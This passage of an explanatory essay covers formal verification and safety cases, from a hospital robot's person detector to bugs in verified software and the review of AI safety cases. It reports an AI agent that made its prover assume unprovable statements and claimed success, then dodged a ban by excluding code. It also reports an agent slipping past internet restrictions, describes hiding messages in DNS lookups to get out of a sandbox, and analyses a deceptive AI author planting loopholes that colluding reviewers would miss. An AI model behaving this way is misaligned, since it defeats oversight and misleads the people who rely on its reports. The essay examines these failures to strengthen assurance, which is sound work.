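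While the robot is running, software can check the detector's output for inconsistencies. If a person five metres away disappears from one image to the next, the detector has probably made a mistake. This check catches a detector that stops reporting a person it had detected, but not one that never reports people at all.

With wheelchair users missing, the robot's log would show about 38 occupied crossings a day instead of the expected 40. The count varies by five or six from day to day, so the shortfall would take about a month to stand out. If the engineers had estimated the expected figure from the detector's own reports, the log would show no shortfall.

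A second sensor gives a stronger check. Suppose the robot also has a laser scanner that misses 1% of wheelchair users, and it brakes if either sensor reports something. The daily risk to wheelchair users falls to about

200 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. That is as low as the original certificate, although the camera is no better than before. The calculation depends on the laser's miss rate for wheelchair users in particular, so someone still has to measure it for them.

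Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend this kind of diversity. They would surround AI components with simpler guards that engineers understand thoroughly. But they point out that a guard for a system such as a self-driving car usually needs AI to perceive other vehicles, so it can have the same weakness it is meant to catch. They also suggest restricting a system to narrow operating conditions. For example, a robot that works only in a locked service corridor encounters fewer kinds of people, which makes "person" easier to ground.

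### Specifications that avoid the hard word

Sanjit Seshia and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend writing requirements for the whole system, which can be easier to state than requirements for its perception. The hospital could require that the robot never touch anyone while moving. In a simulator, a program can check this from the positions and outlines of the simulated bodies.

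Testers can also use a requirement of this kind to find where perception matters. In 2017 Tommaso Dreossi, Alexandre Donzé and Seshia described a method that analyses a system twice, once with a detector that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. If the robot is safe in both cases, for instance because it is far from everyone, the detector's answer doesn't affect safety. Testers can then search for detection errors in situations where the two results differ.

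This removes "person" from the requirement, but the simulator still has to contain people. If its designers included only standing figures, the robot will pass without being tested around anyone in a wheelchair. The designers can at least list the kinds of bodies they included, and a reviewer can read that list much more easily than a neural network's weights.

An advocate of machine checking might go further and write the specification entirely in terms of sensor readings, such as "If the laser reports anything within 1.5 metres, the robot stops within half a second." A program can check this rule against the robot's software and its logs. The rule doesn't require a neural network to identify people, because the robot would stop for a wheelchair as readily as for a nurse.

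But in a corridor 2 metres wide, a robot on the centre line is always 1 metre from both walls, so it would never move. The engineers could make it ignore readings that match a map of the walls, or watch only the area ahead. With each exception, they decide that certain readings can't come from a person. The robot may then ignore a patient who leans against the wall.

The readings need grounding too. A reading of "1.5 metres" matches the distance to a person only if the laser works and the beam hits them. A beam at knee height passes over someone who has fainted on the floor. If tape covers the scanner and it always reports 10 metres, the robot can obey the rule and still run into people.

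So the reply is right that engineers can avoid grounding "person" while the robot is running. They have replaced it with "distance", which is much easier to ground because anybody can test a distance reading with a tape measure. But to decide whether the rule protects patients, they have to compare the readings with real people in the corridor.

### Labels, test cases and borderline decisions

Those comparisons require somebody to say who was in the corridor. AI systems can label images cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn in the 2025 overview that large pre-trained models still get even basic concepts wrong, and a detector trained on those labels can copy the mistakes. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut also requires a label for every combination of concepts. Xu counts 20 independent yes-or-no concepts in the driving benchmark, which gives about a million combinations (2²⁰).

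Finding a complete failure takes far less work. Among 100 people chosen at random from those the robot meets, the chance that none uses a wheelchair is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so a test with 100 real visitors would almost certainly have exposed the fault. A test with 1,000 staff might have missed it if none of them used a wheelchair.

Showing that a repaired detector is good enough takes much longer. To establish with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1 in 2,000 wheelchair users, the hospital needs about 6,000 independent encounters without a miss. The robot meets two wheelchair users a day, so this would take over eight years. The engineers would have to arrange trials instead, and decide which chairs, lighting and postures to include.

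Some cases have no correct label until the hospital chooses one. When a porter pushes a sleeping patient along the corridor, the robot meets both a person and a bed. Suppose patients in beds are 2% of the people it meets, and the detector always reports them as beds, which the robot doesn't brake for. If the hospital counts these patients as persons, the detector's miss rate is about 2%, and the daily risk of a collision is about 4%. If it counts them as beds, the miss rate is 0.05% and the risk is 0.1%. The robot meets the 1% limit only under the second definition, so the hospital has to settle the definition before anyone labels the images.

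## How verified software has failed through its assumptions

Programmers have been writing software with machine-checked proofs for more than 15 years, and other people have searched that software for faults. The faults they found show where errors remain after a machine has checked the proof. Most of this software is infrastructure, such as compilers and encryption libraries, and its specifications are much easier to write than a requirement such as "hurt nobody". Safety proofs about AI will therefore probably contain more specification errors than the proofs about this software.

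### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers and came with a proof that the copies stay consistent in a precisely defined sense.

The researchers read the code, specifications and documentation, and listed places where a function might be missing or wrong. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also ran the servers while a program duplicated and reordered network messages and made disk operations fail. They found 16 bugs.

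| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A test checks a condition that is always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool approves any program if the prover crashes |
| Unverified interface code | 11 | A server erases its old backup before it has saved the new one |

The interface code connects the verified program to the network and the disk. This code, the specification, and the auxiliary tools typically total only a few hundred lines.

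One bug in Chapar arose because its algorithm assumed a network that never loses or repeats messages, but its servers used UDP, which allows both. Suppose Alice stores "NA" under the name "key" and then replaces it with "Request". Bob reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another name. If the network then delivers Alice's first message again, the server restores "NA", and a third client sees Bob's reply without the request he was answering. Chapar's developers replied that the guarantee holds if the communication properties stated in their formal model hold.

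Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer discarded repeated requests. The altered server still passed verification, even though it could add 1 to a counter twice when a client had asked once. The developers said they had known that the specification didn't cover repeated requests. "Linearizability" is the standard term for the property they had proved, but they said their understanding of it, unlike that of Fonseca and colleagues, didn't include handling such requests.

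The faulty build tool belonged to IronFleet too. It stopped reading the verifier's output after the line that reported zero errors, so it missed the next line, which reported that the prover had crashed. None of the serious tool bugs were in the part that reasons about proofs. A tool bug can also persist through many releases. Trail of Bits presented a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that relied on a bug affecting every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

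Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, the notoriously difficult rules servers use to coordinate. They found none in the verified systems. In four widely used systems without proofs, they counted 12 protocol bugs among 555 bug reports from one year. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems do much more and have many more users.

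In a system safety mailing list post titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that a fair comparison would give proof and other techniques the same resources, then see which produced more reliable software. The study can't answer that question, but it does show that the proofs kept errors out of the hardest part of the code and that the developers made mistakes in easier parts.

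### A compiler tested with random programs

CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions. Its developers proved that the main stages of the translation preserve what a program does. Researchers at the University of Utah tested it with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so nobody had to work out the correct output beforehand.

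According to Fonseca and colleagues, this method found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in CompCert. The Utah team, quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), called it "striking" that CompCert had none of the middle-end bugs found in every other compiler. The middle end is the stage that reorganises a program to make it faster. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could no longer make the development version of CompCert produce wrong code.

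CompCert's wrong translations came from the front end, which reads the C program and had not been proved correct at the time. Another fault was in the formal model of the processor, which didn't limit the size of a number that has to fit into 16 bits. As a result, the compiler could produce an instruction that doesn't exist. The assembler, which runs next, rejected it.

A commenter on Regehr's blog post *Trust, But Verify* later recalled that Csmith had also found cases the compiler's back end didn't handle, where the compiler simply stopped with an internal error. The proof covers only translations that the compiler completes, so these failures don't contradict it. They are also safer than a wrong translation, because the programmer notices them immediately.

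### What the seL4 proof assumes

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. It has a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires. Its developers publish the remaining assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, and say which of them further proof could remove.

| Assumption | Could further proof remove it? |
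|---|---|
| About 340 lines of ARM assembly code are correct | Yes, other groups have verified such code |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | Yes, the team did so for an earlier version |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly | Yes, in principle |
| Other devices don't overwrite the kernel's memory | Partly, by verifying the software that controls them |
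| The hardware behaves as the model predicts | Not for a physical chip |
| Secrets can leak only through channels in the model | Only for channels that someone adds to the model |

The last assumption applies only to the proof that secrets stay secret, and the developers say it is false. A program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes, but the model doesn't include timing. The theorem is still valid for the channels it covers, but a customer who reads only "seL4 protects secrets" will expect protection against timing leaks too.

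The list of assumptions has become shorter. The first account of the proof, *seL4*, also assumed a correct compiler. On some processors, automated tools now prove that the compiled kernel matches the C code. An older list from Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4, includes about 600 lines of assembly instead of 340. But relying on these tools instead of the compiler means trusting other programs, including Z3, which the seL4 project acknowledges doesn't provide the same assurance as the proof assistant used for the rest of the kernel.

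The kernel's own memory depends on address tables that the kernel can change. The developers proved a list of conditions that should keep this memory behaving correctly, but they acknowledge that they have not proved the list is complete.

Attackers tested seL4 in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. At the start, hackers could easily have taken over the programme's unmanned helicopter, Little Bird. Engineers then rebuilt parts of its software and used seL4 to separate them. In 2015 a team of professional hackers received access to the part of the computer that ran the camera and failed to break out of it in six weeks. The result shows that the proof's assumptions held well enough against skilled attackers on a real machine, although other new software on the helicopter also helped to keep the attackers out, and the test covers only the attacks that this team tried.

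### Memory that changes without a write

The Rowhammer attack breaks the hardware assumption without exploiting any error in the software. Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away unless the hardware refreshes it, typically every 64 milliseconds. Repeatedly reading one row of memory makes the neighbouring rows leak faster. If a program reads the row often enough between two refreshes, a neighbouring bit can flip, even though the program has no permission to write there.

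Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported in 2014 that they had flipped bits in 110 of 129 memory modules by reading from them repeatedly, in some cases only 139,000 times. A year later, researchers at Google used flipped bits to take full control of a Linux computer. They targeted the tables that record which memory each program may use. A verified kernel also relies on such tables. Its proof can show that the kernel never writes a wrong entry, but it doesn't cover an entry that changes without being written to. seL4's developers make the same point about cosmic rays, which can also flip bits in memory.

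Engineers could include flipped bits in the model. For example, they could assume that at most one bit flips in each block of memory and prove that an error-correcting code repairs it. The proof would depend on that one-bit limit, which somebody has to establish by testing real chips. Protection built into the chips needs testing too. In 2020, researchers could still flip bits in 13 of 42 newer modules that were supposed to resist the attack.

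### Faults in and around AI-written code

Since 2025, AI agents have written verified programs that would once have taken specialists months or years. Ten agents produced lean-zip, a program that compresses files, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for files under one gigabyte. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude tested lean-zip for bugs in spring 2026. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. Claude then ran about 106 million trials with malformed and random files over roughly 19 hours.

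It found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a crash in lean-zip's archive parser, which had no theorems, and a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. Computers with 64-bit arithmetic go back to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the sum came to

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) − 2⁶⁴ = 23.

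The runtime reserved 23 bytes of memory and then let the program read far more data into that space. A 156-byte archive could trigger this by falsely listing a file inside it as enormous.

The theorem about compression is also weaker than it sounds. A program that leaves every file unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy it. To rule that out, a reader needs further theorems or has to check the size of a compressed file.

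Other agents have made mistakes in what they set out to prove. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. The prover confirmed all 49,280 statements it had to check. For most modules, these statements established only that the program wouldn't fail while running, for instance by reading outside its memory, and not that it computed the right result.

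Two errors got through for this reason. In the first, an encryption routine packed two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest version of the FrodoKEM scheme but wrong for larger ones. It passed the standard test cases for the smallest version and failed those for the others. In the second, the agent combined the inputs to an SSH encryption key in the wrong order. The connection seemed to work until the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. A test between two copies of the agent's program would have passed, because both would have derived the same wrong key.

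An agent in this project also told the prover to assume statements it couldn't prove, then reported success. A person noticed, and Philipp prohibited such assumptions. The agent then excluded sections of code from verification instead. Excluding code is sometimes legitimate, so a simple ban wasn't possible.

In a later project, described in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) planted errors to see what verification would miss. One error swapped the two endings of a proof checker, so it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. This version passed verification because the proof covered the checker's decision but not the message it printed. Agents then extended the proof to the choice of message, and verification caught all 23 planted errors of this kind. The few lines that do the printing still have no proof.

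### Whether reading would have caught the errors

Readers found errors that automated checks had missed in libcrux, an encryption library from the company Cryspen. People wrote most of this code, as far as its critics and developers report. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), written during a bitter public dispute between the two companies, identifies two errors in the formal specification of the encryption standard ML-KEM.

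One error concerns rounding. To round a division to the nearest whole number, a program can add half the divisor first and then round down. When the divisor is 2, it should add 1. The specification added 1,664, which is correct for a neighbouring function that divides by 3,329. For an input of zero, the specification therefore gave

(0 + 1,664) / 2 = 832

instead of 0. The program itself was right. A complete proof attempt would have failed, because a correct program can't match a wrong specification, and someone would then have found the mistake. But according to Symbolic Software, the build settings accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, while the documentation listed the module as verified.

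Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen had written the faulty specification. On the day Symbolic Software published its findings, he stated in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that nobody had found bugs in libcrux's verified code. His experience with an older library, HACL*, is similar to the record elsewhere. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found errors in the supporting C code, which has only 1,800 lines, compared with the 135,000 generated from the verified source.

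*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, Symbolic Software, 2026) counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. The table combines them with those faults in the other projects that can be sorted the same way.

| Software | Specifications and proof text | Tools | Unverified code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 2 |
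| AI-written security software in SPARK | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Two thirds of these 33 faults were in unverified code. The proportion is only a rough guide, because the investigators searched in different ways and may have chosen software they expected to be faulty. A count of zero for tools can also mean that nobody examined them. Another paper, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), reports three kinds of mismatch between Rust code and the version that a translation tool called hax passes to the verifier.

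A clear list of assumptions could have prevented some of these failures. Anyone who knows UDP would have objected to Chapar's assumption that messages never arrive twice. But another bug in Chapar came from a library that kept part of a message after failing to send it and attached the fragment to the next one. The library's documentation didn't mention this behaviour, so a reader would have had no reason to object. Similarly, the assumption that the Lean runtime is correct is easy to understand, but it wouldn't help a reader discover that one addition in the runtime goes wrong for very large numbers.

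Testing found the runtime error, both SPARK errors and most of CompCert's faults. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they report. They designed it after finding many of those bugs, so it might do less well on new systems. The toolkit misses the check whose condition is always true, a mistake that a careful reader can see in a few lines of code.

Reading and testing also work together. The developers of seL4 describe their assumptions as the place for people to focus their scrutiny. For the hospital robot, "the robot stops within half a second on a wet floor with a full trolley" is a better assumption to list than "the brakes always work", because a technician can test it.

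### Replacing assumptions with proofs

Many of the faulty assumptions concerned software, and further proof can remove those. Agents could verify lean-zip's archive parser and prove that the runtime's addition never exceeds its limit. Philipp has removed an assumption of this kind from part of the verification tool Verus, which normally relies on the solver Z3 being correct. Agents modified Z3 to produce certificates, and verified checkers accepted the certificates for all 3,726 queries that Verus generated from 20 programs.

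Each further proof needs its own specification. To show that Verus had sent Z3 the correct queries, the agents formally defined the meaning of one of Verus's internal languages. Four of six independent reviews found faults in this definition, while the agents' own validation program reported complete success every time. In one case, two programs interpreted the same symbol differently, so a false proof could pass as certified. The first steps of Verus's translation, from Rust to that internal language, still have no proof.

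To prevent errors like the one in the SSH key, *The Prover Is the Judge* suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their written ones. A prover could then have rejected the wrong order of ingredients. The ML-KEM example shows that experts can get a formal specification wrong too. But many programs could share one published specification, and every team that tried to prove a correct program against it would have a chance to discover the mistake.

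## Who reviews a safety case, and how much of it AI can review

After programs have checked every proof about the hospital robot, a person still has to decide whether the robot may start work. That person needs the safety case, which combines the proofs with test results, inspection records and reasons for believing the assumptions. Defence Standard 00-56, which the UK Ministry of Defence uses for military equipment, requires a safety case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid. A program can check validity if the argument is formal, but whether the case is comprehensible or compelling depends on who reads it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also describes safety cases as "defensible", which suggests that an author has to answer a reader's questions.

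### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers usually build a safety case from the top down. They start with a broad claim, such as "The robot is safe enough to use in this corridor", and keep dividing it into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence. The evidence might be a test log, a technician's report or a checked proof. At each division, they argue that the narrower claims together establish the broader one.

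In *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (2013), John Rushby separates two questions about a safety case: whether its conclusion follows from its premises, and whether those premises are true. In principle, engineers can express the first question in logic and have a program answer it. Answering the second takes human experience and depends on how much the engineers know about the system, its surroundings and its hazards. Rushby considers doubt about the premises the main problem.

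Suppose a company trains an AI agent in a sandbox, a group of computers that it has closed off from the internet. Its safety case contains this argument:

1. Every message that reaches an outside computer has passed through the filter.
2. The filter lets through only messages to computers on the approved list.
3. Therefore, every message that reaches an outside computer is going to a computer on the approved list.

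The argument is valid. A checker takes any message that reaches an outside computer, derives from premise 1 that the message passed through the filter, and derives from premise 2 that its destination is on the list.

But before a computer can contact a website by name, it has to ask a name server for the site's numerical address. If these requests leave the sandbox by another route, premise 1 is false, and the agent could hide a message in the name it looks up. The checker would still accept the argument. A network engineer might object to premise 1 immediately, but a logician who knew nothing about networks probably wouldn't.

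Such gaps occur in practice. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

Small doubts about premises also add up. If an argument has 20 premises and reviewers have a 1% doubt about each, the doubt about the conclusion can be as high as 20%, even if a program has checked every step.

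### The dispute over formal arguments

Formalising a safety case lets a program find missing steps or contradictions that readers overlook among hundreds of claims. If the hospital replaces the robot's detector, the program can also list every claim that depended on the old one.

In *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), Patrick Graydon questioned whether these benefits outweighed the drawbacks. He surveyed the proposals and the evidence for them, and suggested experiments to settle the question. He worried, among other things, that fewer people can read formal logic than ordinary language. A nurse who knows that patients sometimes faint in the corridor can't challenge a premise written in notation she doesn't understand. People often misjudge what even short formulas permit, so formalizing a safety case might exclude useful reviewers without making the remaining ones more accurate.

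In 2020, Robin Bloomfield and Rushby proposed a compromise called Assurance 2.0. Safety case authors write the claims in ordinary language but try to make every step deductive, so the conclusion must be true if the premises are. This moves the doubt into the premises, where reviewers can look for "defeaters", or reasons the argument could fail.

For the sandbox, a reviewer might write "Some messages leave by a route that avoids the filter" next to premise 1. The engineers then list every service that connects the sandbox to the outside, block the name requests and add test results. Another reviewer may object that the list predates last month's software update, so the engineers' answer is also open to doubt. The review ends when nobody can find another credible defeater or when the people responsible accept the doubt that remains. Software can track which defeaters have answers, but it can't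 establish that the reviewers have thought of every defeater.

Assurance 2.0 also asks how strongly a piece of evidence favours a claim over the alternative. One way to measure this is to divide the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false:

P(evidence | claim) / P(evidence | not claim).

Suppose the claim is that the robot's detector recognises wheelchair users as reliably as everyone else, and the alternative is that it misses all of them. With the hospital's figures, a test with 100 random visitors would finish without a miss 95% of the time under the claim and 0.56% of the time under the alternative. A test without a miss is therefore about 170 times as likely under the claim, which makes it strong evidence. If the test instead used 1,000 staff, all on foot, a result without a miss would be equally likely either way, so it would not support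 the claim even though the test was ten times larger.

Some defeaters concern hazards outside the system as its engineers have defined it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that serious accidents often happen when every component works as specified but the components interact in unexpected ways. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who analysed a prescription-drug monitoring system and a police face-recognition system, each along with the people and institutions around it, and found hazards others had missed. A formal check of either system alone couldn't have found these hazards, because its model wouldn't have included those people.

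Bloomfield and Rushby want people to understand almost completely how a system works if it may fail no more than once in a billion uses. They consider this infeasible for today's neural networks, so they prefer to put simpler guards around AI. They call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative".

### Safety cases at AI companies

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced AI should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests such systems, has helped write example safety cases. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues, some of whom worked at the institute, published a template for arguing that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks. The developer describes how an attack could cause harm, chooses test tasks that stand in for the attack, and shows that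 the model fails them. A reviewer has to judge whether a model that fails these tasks would also fail at the attack. The argument no longer holds once a model can pass the tests.

Developers' plans mostly assigned the review to their own staff and boards. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, Anthropic planned to write an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Google DeepMind assigned reviews to internal councils, and OpenAI assigned them to an internal Safety Advisory Group. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, this group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

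On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, stating that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for this documentation. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges as models become more capable.

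卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report, describes the proposed review:

1. The training team explains how it will keep the model aligned, contain it and monitor it.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and assesses the risk independently. The training team has to respond.
3. A head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
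4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check its contents.
5. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause the affected runs.

The dissent report makes someone responsible for looking for defeaters, so the search doesn't depend on a colleague volunteering to criticise the plan. But everyone with a veto works for the company. thezvi would like to give vetoes to the board and some technical staff as well, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. He thinks the full list is far better than current practice, but he doesn't think carrying it out would be a sufficient safety case for very advanced AI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines also leave out deployment.

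OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage. It adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, but does not promise that it will.

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, argues that staff who work on safety notice risks first and need to discuss them freely with independent experts. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety case programme. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that it dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, a reviewer inside a company depends on it for information and employment.

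### What outside reviewers could add

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine developers' safety claims with access to staff and to confidential information, including model internals and training processes. They define four levels of assurance and recommend the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

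Under this plan, an audit report would list its assumptions and the conditions for it to remain valid, and would lapse automatically when an important assumption stopped being true. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would read the full report. The public would get a summary or a redacted version.

Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. Safety cases have failed in this way before. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer had recently prepared a safety case, which an independent adviser had supported. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the case had missed the danger and that the people who worked on it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The case was written for people to read, but this did not ensure that they looked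 for defeaters.

### What ARIA wants people to audit

ARIA, the British research agency behind the *Safeguarded AI* programme, has changed its plans considerably since 2024 but still wants people to audit the basis of each guarantee. In the 2024 thesis, David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, planned a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only within proven limits. AI would help write the world model and specification, search for proofs, and train a network easier to verify. Teams of people would audit the world models.

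ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that Dalrymple cancelled the competition for a team to develop the specialised AI in November 2025. General-purpose models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, his successor, published a new thesis in May 2026.

| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that a gatekeeper works and build international support for using it with powerful AI | Make software and infrastructure more resilient |
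| AI that does the work | Models with special training | General-purpose models with better tools |
| First applications | Physical systems such as electricity grids | Cybersecurity, with physical systems to follow |
| What people must audit | World models | Specifications and the assumptions around them |

The programme moved £18 million from training AI to building tools. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

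The last row of the table is mostly a change of emphasis, because the assumptions around a specification include the world model. Ammann argues that as AI produces more proofs and checkers accept them, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". For the robot, those include the meaning of "collision" and the assumption that the brakes work.

People would need help to keep up with AI agents that write specifications all day. The thesis lists several kinds of tools that ARIA wants researchers to develop:

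- Authoring tools would let people and AI write models and specifications together, in text or diagrams.
- Elicitation tools would help people express goals and knowledge that they haven't put into words, including when different people hold different parts of it.
- Auditing tools would look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.
- Oversight tools would direct people's attention to the decisions that need it most and record where each change came from.

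Other tools would help teams revise their models and watch for observations that don't fit them. The company HASH leads this part of the programme. Ammann expects that if it succeeds, a small team of people could audit the work of a much larger group of AI agents. The thesis describes these tools as goals and gives no measurements of how well people audit with them.

Some of the planned tools could add to the trusted base. Ammann wants to store models and proofs as structured data that AI agents can work with directly, instead of as text files. A person would then see a specification only through software that turns the data into words or a diagram, so that software would have to be trusted too. If it left out an exception such as "unless the robot is carrying blood", the reviewer would approve a different rule from the one the checker used.

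### Persuading people who did not produce the proof

Ammann points out that a proof is useful only to people who are willing to act on it. A regulator who receives a certificate from a robot's manufacturer needs a reason to believe that the certificate applies to that robot's software and not to some other program.

A cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, can link the certificate to the software on the robot. Changing even one character of the software almost certainly changes the hash. The certificate can include the hash of the verified software, and an inspector can compare it with the hash of the software on the robot. If they match, the proof covers the robot's software, but the detector could still be dirty or the corridor could differ from the model.

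The manufacturer may also want to keep its software secret. Ammann mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company convince others that it has a valid proof without revealing the confidential details. The regulator would still need to read the specification. If that were secret too, the regulator would learn only that the robot satisfies some rule, which could be as weak as "the robot never exceeds the speed of sound".

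### How well AI can review

AI could help with much of the audit, most simply as a critic that looks for counterexamples. Given the robot's specification, a critic might report that the robot could wait in front of a fire exit all night. A program can confirm that the specification permits this, and a nurse can judge whether it is acceptable, so neither check depends on trusting the critic.

Most measurements of AI critics use ordinary code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise AI-written programs. For naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its criticism to that of human reviewers 63% of the time, and it found more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it found about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. Current models probably do better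 than this two-year-old critic, but it is easier to score whether a model has found a bug in code than whether it has noticed a missing rule.

Another method translates a formal specification back into plain language and compares the result with the original request. *Clover* (Sun and colleagues, 2023) starts with a program, a formal specification and an English explanation. An AI reconstructs some of these from the others, and the system accepts the set only if the reconstructions match the originals. On small, textbook-style programs, it accepted up to 87% of the correct sets and none of the incorrect ones. Because the method looks for disagreements between versions, it will miss a requirement that the original request, the specification and the program all omit.

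Developers can also ask several AI systems to formalise the same request independently, then have people judge the cases where the versions differ, as users of PICK do.

If all the versions agree, the evidence is weaker than it looks. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write programs from the same specification and ran a million tests on each. Different programs failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

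Suppose each of three systems has a 10% chance of leaving out an important exception. If their errors are independent, all three will leave it out 0.1% of the time. But if half of each system's 10% chance comes from an ambiguity in the request that misleads all three, they will all leave it out about 5% of the time, or 50 times as often.

Independent reviews can still be useful, as they were for the faulty language definition in Philipp's work on Verus. But two of the six reviews missed the definition's faults, so a team that commissioned only one review might have approved it.

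### An author with something to hide

The errors discussed so far are accidental, but an AI that wants its system approved might deliberately put a loophole that reviewers are likely to miss in the specification. If the reviewers are copies of that AI, it can predict what they will overlook. They might also share its aims and keep quiet about the loophole.

Suppose reviewers catch 99% of loopholes, and the author can privately test its ideas on copies of them. If it tries 300 loopholes and the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

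1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A reviewer that is excellent on average may provide little protection against an author who can practise getting arguments past it. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That advantage applies only to the claim being proved, so it doesn't help if the AI also chose the claim.

Defenders of AI review can reply that people don't have to trust an AI critic to use its objections, because whether the specification permits a counterexample doesn't depend on the aims of the AI that found it. One honest critic among ten is enough to expose a loophole if people can check its counterexample. Developers can make it more likely that a critic exposes a loophole by using critics from different companies, keeping the critics' methods secret from the author, and limiting how often the author may submit a new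 version.

The difficulty is what to conclude when no critic objects. Developers can estimate how much silence is worth by planting loopholes and counting how many the critics find. Suppose a specification has a 20% chance of containing a serious loophole, and the critics find 95% of the planted ones without raising false alarms. If they report nothing, the chance of a loophole falls to

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2%.

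But the people who plant loopholes can plant only the kinds they have thought of. If the critics would find just 30% of the loopholes a clever author might write, then finding none reduces the chance that the safety case contains one only to about 15%.

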